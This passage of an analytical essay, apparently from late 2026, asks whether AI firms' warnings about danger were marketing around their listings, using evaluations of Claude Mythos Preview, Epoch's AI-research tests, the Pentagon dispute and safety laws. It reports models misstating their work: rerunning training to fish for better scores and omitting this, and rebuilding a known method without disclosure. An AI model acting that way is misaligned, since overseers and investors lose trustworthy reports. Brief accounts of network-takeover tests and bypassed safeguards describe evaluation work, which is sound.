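Pledges that depend on competitors also commit a company to little. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, Anthropic proposed suspending frontier development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition widely seen as almost impossible to meet soon. A company with weak models could make that promise as easily as one with strong models, since neither would expect to have to stop work.

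A company can have more to lose from an unconditional pledge. An October 2023 brief on signaling in AI from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, defined costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it failed to follow through. A public promise to test every model qualifies if somebody would punish the company for breaking it, even though announcing it is free.

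Investors do not seem very eager to punish a company for recommending measures that it won't commit to alone. The Star reported that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its internal guidelines to separate its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. In late May, it closed a funding round that reportedly valued it at $965 billion.

#### Holding back a product

Holding back a product costs sales. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first that November. CSET's case study of language models treated the delay as a costly signal. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. In hindsight the delay looks expensive, because ChatGPT became the product that most people associate with AI.

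Yet withholding a model is a poor signal of its capability. A company with a weak model loses few sales by withholding it, and outsiders can't test the company's claims. Withholding therefore costs an exaggerator less than an accurate company, whereas a credible signal in Spence's model must cost the exaggerator more. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in 2026 is better evidence than complete secrecy, because selected organizations could try the model.

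Partial restrictions are less expensive. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so most customers would rarely have noticed.

#### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took a larger risk when it refused the US military's terms. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24, 2026,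 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. The company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In February, the president had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

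Courts have disagreed about whether this was retaliation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled against the government in one of two parallel cases, saying officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and rejected the company's free-speech claim, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

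Whatever officials intended, Anthropic knew on February 26 that refusing would put its government business at risk. The contract was worth about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the loss looks small now. The risk was harder to judge in February, when nobody knew how far the government would go or how many commercial customers would follow its lead.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cares about the limits it set on weapons and surveillance. It is much weaker evidence about how good Claude is, because a company with overrated models would have lost the same contract by refusing. At most, it suggests that Anthropic's managers will give up money for a stated principle, and such people may be somewhat less likely to exaggerate on other subjects.

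#### The export controls

On June 12, days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and the more powerful Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It said the directive had not specified the security concern and called the matter a "misunderstanding" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

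Losing its two newest models for more than two weeks was expensive for Anthropic, but the controls do not look like a penalty for its views on safety. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic also did not choose the shutdown to stand by a principle, so the shutdown cannot count as a signal in Spence's sense.

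Anthropic's S-1 nevertheless describes both episodes as political risks. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the company fears being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" for its safety positions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The company says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy and backing political groups. That is a real ongoing risk, though the Pentagon dispute is the clearest case of Anthropic being harmed by a position it could have dropped.

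#### Can costly acts pay for themselves?

Skeptics reply that the companies make their money back, because a model that only a few organizations may use seems more valuable and a reputation for responsibility attracts cautious customers. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than others.

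The reply is strong when a company withholds a model from everyone, since a company with nothing special to withhold can benefit in the same way. It is weaker when a company admits outside evaluators, as Anthropic did this autumn. If the evaluators get enough access and may publish what they find, a company that exaggerates has much more to fear from them than an accurate one. Of the companies' recent acts, admitting evaluators comes closest to the 10 and 30 percent in the example. Anthropic may well profit from it, but a company with inflated claims would have trouble doing the same.

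### Did the warnings follow the share sales?

If companies warn about AI's dangers to help sell shares, their warnings should become more frequent or stronger as a sale approaches, and less so afterward.

The basic message is much older than the listings. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The Star noted that OpenAI has been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capability. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

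But the companies were raising private money for most of those years, so there is no clean "before" period for comparison. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. A critic can say that only the audience for the pitch changed, from a few large investors to the general public.

The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In June Anthropic called recursive self-improvement plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted that it would arrive by March 2028. By September Amodei was warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic published its S-1 six weeks later. But the models were also improving quickly, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so an honest company would also have given more urgent warnings at about that time.

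Coincidences of timing were also hard to avoid, because both companies were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, according to The Star. At that rate, between a third and half of all two-week periods would include a launch by any one company. The June coincidence was also looser than it sounds, because OpenAI's model in that comparison, GPT-5.5, had come out in late April, about six weeks before the company announced its IPO filing.

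OpenAI's conduct in September fits the share-sale theory poorly, since Altman endorsed the slowdown on the same day he explained why the IPO would have to wait. Anthropic offers a better test in 2027, because its staff and early investors still have shares to sell and a typical 180-day lock-up would end in mid-May. If Anthropic's warnings became noticeably milder after that, without any improvement in safety to explain the change, the theory would look much stronger.

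People with no AI product to sell have issued similar warnings. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, has also warned of them. The third winner, Yann LeCun, thinks they are wrong. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a discussion among TechCrunch editors, reports Anthony Ha's view that Coxon differed from the executives because he sacrificed his career for his judgment.

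These people show that someone with no product to promote can sincerely believe in the danger and say so, though none of them can vouch for the performance of the models now on sale. Their warnings make it more plausible that companies making accurate claims also warn often, which moves the ratio in the worked example toward one.

### How investors, customers and the public react

Investors seem fairly relaxed about such warnings. Two days before Amodei's essay, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, described the prospect of an AI apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish". Kirsten Korosec, another TechCrunch editor, suggested that the market might value a company more highly if its models seemed more dangerous, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day despite the warnings in its prospectus, so the warnings did not deter every buyer, but nobody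 can know what the share price would have been without them.

Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. She blames part of this distrust on Amodei's habit of associating AI with safety. She notes that by the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements because any of these might remind passengers of a crash. Amodei instead attributes the distrust to the industry not yet having delivered enough of the benefits it promised.

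Gary Marcus told AFP that the companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". If Gioino is right, that talk may be making the backlash worse. The polls cannot settle this because they measure opinion of AI in general, not the effect of hearing a warning.

To separate the two, researchers could give randomly chosen investors or customers the same description of a company, with or without a warning about its next model, and ask what they would pay for its shares or product. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can also compare the share price's movement after each warning with the wider market's. They would need to choose weeks with little other news about the company, which rules out the week Amodei published his September essay.

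## Were the capabilities overstated?

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview is the easiest to check of the warnings AI companies gave in 2026, because it described an existing model that outsiders could test. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as good. It called the program Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

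*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic said the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human help. These are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. The model had also combined several flaws into single attacks.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning finding flaws in software and exploiting them. Finding a flaw could mean noticing that a program will write past the end of the memory reserved for a user's input. Exploiting it means working out an input that makes the program crash or run the attacker's own instructions. An attacker needs both skills, but a model can be much better at one than the other.

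### What the skeptics doubted

The first objection was that outsiders could not evaluate Anthropic's model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a skeptic who made this complaint and also found it unclear under what conditions the model had found the vulnerabilities and what role humans had played. The skeptic suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Marcus himself found it telling that Anthropic said very little about the model's overall abilities, though he added that AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm.

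Critics also wanted to know the false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. Anthropic's announcement did not include one. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 flaws and 50 are real. If an engineer needs an hour to dismiss each false alarm, the other 950 will take about six months of work, and a list of the 50 real flaws would not show that time.

Other people pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, had made an explainer video about Mythos that some critics thought alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered, "I'm 50/50 on that".

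### What outside tests of Mythos found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

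The second kind simulates an attack on a whole network. AISI's exercise "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

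These networks were easier targets than those of most real companies. They had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

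The broadest check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. This kind of index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch then measured how far each model lay above the straight-line trend since early 2025.

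Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in models' ability to exploit flaws, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace of progress, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch also explained why so many people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the organizations in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks. The gap became visible on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench, which provides a model with descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and scores how much control over the browser the model gains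 from each.

Combining the tests required some judgment. Another of the newer benchmarks, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws, and its creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of them let an attacker run code of their choice. Epoch therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50 percent or more gave a similar result. One of the tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, but AISI's simulated networks also contributed a lot, so the finding doesn't depend only on Anthropic's test.

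#### Finding flaws

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no public benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations had recorded. The count rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, just as Mythos Preview became available.

That looks impressive, but the organizations were also spending far more on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid them to look. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding a new one,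 so this only partly undercuts Anthropic.)

The hardest test was curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had reportedly already searched with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

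Skeptics had asked about false positives. Four out of five findings were false alarms, which is a high rate, but curl's maintainers remarked on how few there were in total, and the internet company Cloudflare said much the same. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. It concluded that the model's advantage in this half of the job is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, which could still save a security team a lot of time.

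Anthropic's claim of a leap was therefore right about exploiting flaws, if seven months of ordinary progress counts as a leap. Checking whether it was right about finding them would be expensive. It would mean giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws each one finds.

Later in 2026, AI agents attacked real companies, which made it harder to dismiss warnings like Anthropic's as fantasy. But those incidents involved other models or other conditions, so they don't show how large an advance Mythos Preview was in April.

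### Can AI do AI research?

OpenAI's forecast of recursive self-improvement by March 2028 and Amodei's September warning both depend on AI being able to do AI research. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May in *Import AI 455* that AI could already automate "a major component of AI R&D". His reason was that the vast majority of people he met at frontier developers now wrote code entirely through AI systems.

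People often cite evidence that AI can write code for researchers or make a research team faster as if it proved that AI can replace the team, which is much harder.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of the hardest one. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned to predict text. Each model could use 3,000 hours on specialized chips, without internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

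Each model was scored on how much its own technique improved on a strong existing method, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement over that method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a technique that scored 51.5 would get 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 percent, and Claude Fable 5 got 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement. A generous assessment would give Sol 35 percent, but its technique made training significantly slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to.

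Both models then overstated their results in their write-ups. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the better ones. If scores typically vary by about one point, the best of ten runs of a useless technique will look about 1.5 points better than the average run. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

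Staff at an AI company may read many such write-ups from the company's own models every day. If they don't check them carefully, they could come to believe in capabilities the models don't have and pass the exaggeration on to investors in good faith. Their claims would still be overstated because the evidence for them would be bad.

Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing this, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Evidently, the models still had difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

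The study covers one technique and a few models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

#### Faster research with people in charge

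The evidence better supports the more modest claim that AI makes human researchers faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

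The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only if one counts Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace.

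*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but investors must rely on METR's reading of documents that METR thought were open to several interpretations.

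Some researchers accept the acceleration and doubt that AI caused so much of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI assistance doubles effective labor and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress doubles. Companies have a strong incentive to buy more computing power when their researchers have more ideas to test, so effective labor and computing power probably rose together. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

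Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large increase in the code Anthropic produces implies a much smaller increase in the speed of its research. If a researcher spends half their time planning, reading results and waiting for experiments, even instant coding can only double their pace. When code takes less effort to write, people are also tempted to test ideas they would once have skipped, so some of the extra code is less valuable. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

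METR's reviewers found that Anthropic's safety reports leaned toward understating automated research, the opposite of what one would expect if the company were using the reports to advertise it. In May, METR (2026) said that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the staff survey it relied on provided little evidence and the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

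Anthropic may have understated in its official risk reports how much its models were speeding up research. A company can have reasons to understate capabilities too, since crossing a threshold may oblige it to take precautions. The same capability can therefore appear greater in a public essay than in a report on whether the company must act.

### Was there anything to slow down?

Taken literally, Burry's claim that there is "nothing AI to slow down" implies that language models are not improving in any way a slowdown would affect.

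Mathematics provides unusually clear evidence against the claim that capabilities were overstated, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line without anyone having to trust the company that announces it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the ordinary proof and a computer-checkable version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

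These results show that the best models can do original work of the highest difficulty, at least where they can get their answers checked. They are weaker evidence about tasks without a clear answer, and the companies chose which successes to announce. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 percent across tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Few employers would be satisfied with that score, since Epoch graded the models by the standards it expects of its staff.

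Progress had sped up even before the September warnings. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving quickly in the abilities most relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

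#### Who forecast best?

If the companies had been exaggerating for years, cautious forecasters should have predicted progress more accurately than they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecast in a survey with the actual results. The forecasters expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to be 40 percent, and it was 40.7. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60 percent and models reached 72.6. Their largest error was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Anthropic's warning a few months later was about hacking.

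In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of AI progress over a longer period of 18 months. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but he still guessed that models would reach only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

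Company leaders were slightly too optimistic in one of the most direct tests so far of executives' predictions. This is some evidence of exaggeration, but their predictions were more accurate than those of the superforecasters. Amodei's September prediction about a botnet cannot be scored until its window closes in September 2027.

#### What drives the progress

A company hiding a technical stall would have trouble producing good measurements of its recent progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 with the same kind of chart for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Loss keeps falling over time in both charts.

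Kaplan warned against relying on loss alone, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The charts also come from the companies themselves.

More surprisingly, he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms, but still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not get much bigger, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*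 (2026).

This matters to anyone who expected AI to stall because training runs can't keep growing. It also lends some support to Burry's claim that competitors are catching up, because a rival who learns a better algorithm can use it without matching Anthropic's spending. That spending is large even if individual training runs are modest. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

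### Was the talk a cover for slowing growth?

Burry wrote his post about two weeks before the end of the third quarter, and he turned out to be right that growth was slowing, at least at Anthropic. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gave the first figures for the quarter in mid-October. Anthropic's amended prospectus put revenue at $17 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue had grown 144 percent in the second quarter. The increase in quarterly revenue also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to about $5.4 billion in the third.

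This is slow only by Anthropic's standards, since revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated Anthropic's usual growth at tenfold a year, or 78 percent a quarter. The third quarter fell well short of that, but the second and third together averaged about 89 percent. A single quarter is a poor guide, as is any one moment within it. Zitron published his June essay on the slowdown near the end of the quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled.

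Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Growth would have been about 52 percent without them, so they explain little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time. He writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer.

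If he is right, investors can learn something about competition from the slowdown, but little about whether AI as a whole has stalled. Some of the customers Anthropic lost switched from Claude to another company's better model, Astra, so they are still buying AI.

A slowdown alone doesn't show that the September warnings were a cover. When Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 without third-quarter results, some people accused it of hiding them. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare accounts to the required standard, and that investors could work out the results anyway. The figures had been in the news since mid-October, and Anthropic added them to the prospectus on November 2, more than two weeks before it priced the shares. If it had meant the warnings to hide the slowdown from IPO buyers, publishing the figures in time defeated that purpose. OpenAI is harder to judge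 because it is private and doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts.

### Verdicts

These verdicts rest on the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Claim | Verdict | What could change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting flaws (Anthropic) | Borne out | Tests on well-defended networks, which would show how much the leap matters in practice |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws (Anthropic) | Undecided | A comparison with an older model on the same code and budget |
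| AI is speeding up AI research (Anthropic) | Borne out, but the size of the effect is undecided | The evidence that Anthropic redacted |
| Recursive self-improvement will arrive by March 2028 (OpenAI) | Undecided | Repeats of Epoch's research test with newer models |
| Their new training techniques worked (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5) | Exaggerated | Nothing likely, since Epoch checked the runs |
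| There is nothing to slow down (Burry) | Exaggerated | A plateau lasting several releases |
| Growth is slowing (Burry) | Borne out for Anthropic's third quarter | Fourth-quarter results |
| The warnings are a cover for slowing growth (Burry) | Undecided, with little evidence in favor | Internal messages about why the companies spoke when they did |

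## Would safety regulation expose exaggerated claims or shield them?

Several of the companies' claims remain unsettled because the companies hold the evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A strong safety law could require developers to show such evidence to outsiders, while a weak one could let them write their own tests, report the results confidentially and tell investors that they comply with the law.

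In a letter to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, among others, the British politician Darren Jones described a debate about AI that ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in" (quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). He wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Almost any competent safety law will help if the danger is real, but if the danger is marketing, a law helps only if it makes someone check what the companies say.

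### What the companies asked for

OpenAI made its main request on September 9, 2026, three days before the executives called for a slowdown. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. His list included:

- common tests and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity
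- clear rules for reporting incidents
- better national preparedness
- shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement

He also wanted developers to monitor their models for misbehavior and to notify any organization whose systems a model breaks into. The rules would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable models.

Exaggeration would be harder if every developer took the same tests under the same conditions, because inflated claims would stand out. Shared measures of self-improvement would also help outsiders check OpenAI's forecast that self-improvement will arrive by March 2028. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", a more modest statement than one would expect from a company trying to make its products sound dangerous.

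Rules based on capability would also discourage some exaggerated claims, because a company that announced a model able to cripple the internet would face the strictest duties and prompt testers to look for that ability. California's current law applies based on the computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue, so claiming a dangerous capability there brings no extra duties.

Amodei asked for more than OpenAI did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that he wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from its first day. Hassabis preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organization that regulates US brokerage firms under SEC oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a board that includes independent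 technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

Under Demis Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. A watchdog would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deception abilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It would also use capability benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and the SEC might oversee it, Fortune (2026) reported. If so, the SEC, which reviews prospectuses, would supervise an organization that knows how well the models perform. That would help investors only if the watchdog could publish its results or pass them to the SEC's examiners.

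By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, and Musk had suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models (Rubio-Licht, 2026, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals would have a strong motive to expose exaggerated claims, but also to understate good results.

A weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can release a model without first giving testers access, as Anthropic reportedly did that month. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April had provided some of the best public evidence about any of the companies' claims, but according to City AM, AISI did not get access to the later Mythos 5.1 before its release.

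Congress is considering several mandatory schemes, none of which had become law by early December. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill whose September version would have required developers to let outside evaluators into their development process. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behavior by themselves. She thought they also needed measurement standards and a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

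### What existing laws make someone check

| Law | Who tests the models | What the public sees | Would an inflated capability claim come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The developer's safety framework and summaries of its risk tests | Probably not, unless an employee reports it |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside assessors, if a developer hires them | Information about the assessors | Only if the developer publishes the findings |
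| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Much the same as under SB 53 | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The developer, with an outside auditor checking compliance | The same kind of reports, plus a redacted audit | Possibly, if the developer skipped or misreported a test |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the EU's AI Office if it decides to | What the European Commission releases, without business secrets | Possibly, for dangerous abilities |

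#### California

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize its risk tests, their results and how far outsiders were involved.

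The developer chooses the tests and decides what result would count as dangerous. It may redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must summarize for the state's Office of Emergency Services any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. That is unfortunate for investors, because internal use would provide the best evidence about whether AI can do AI research.

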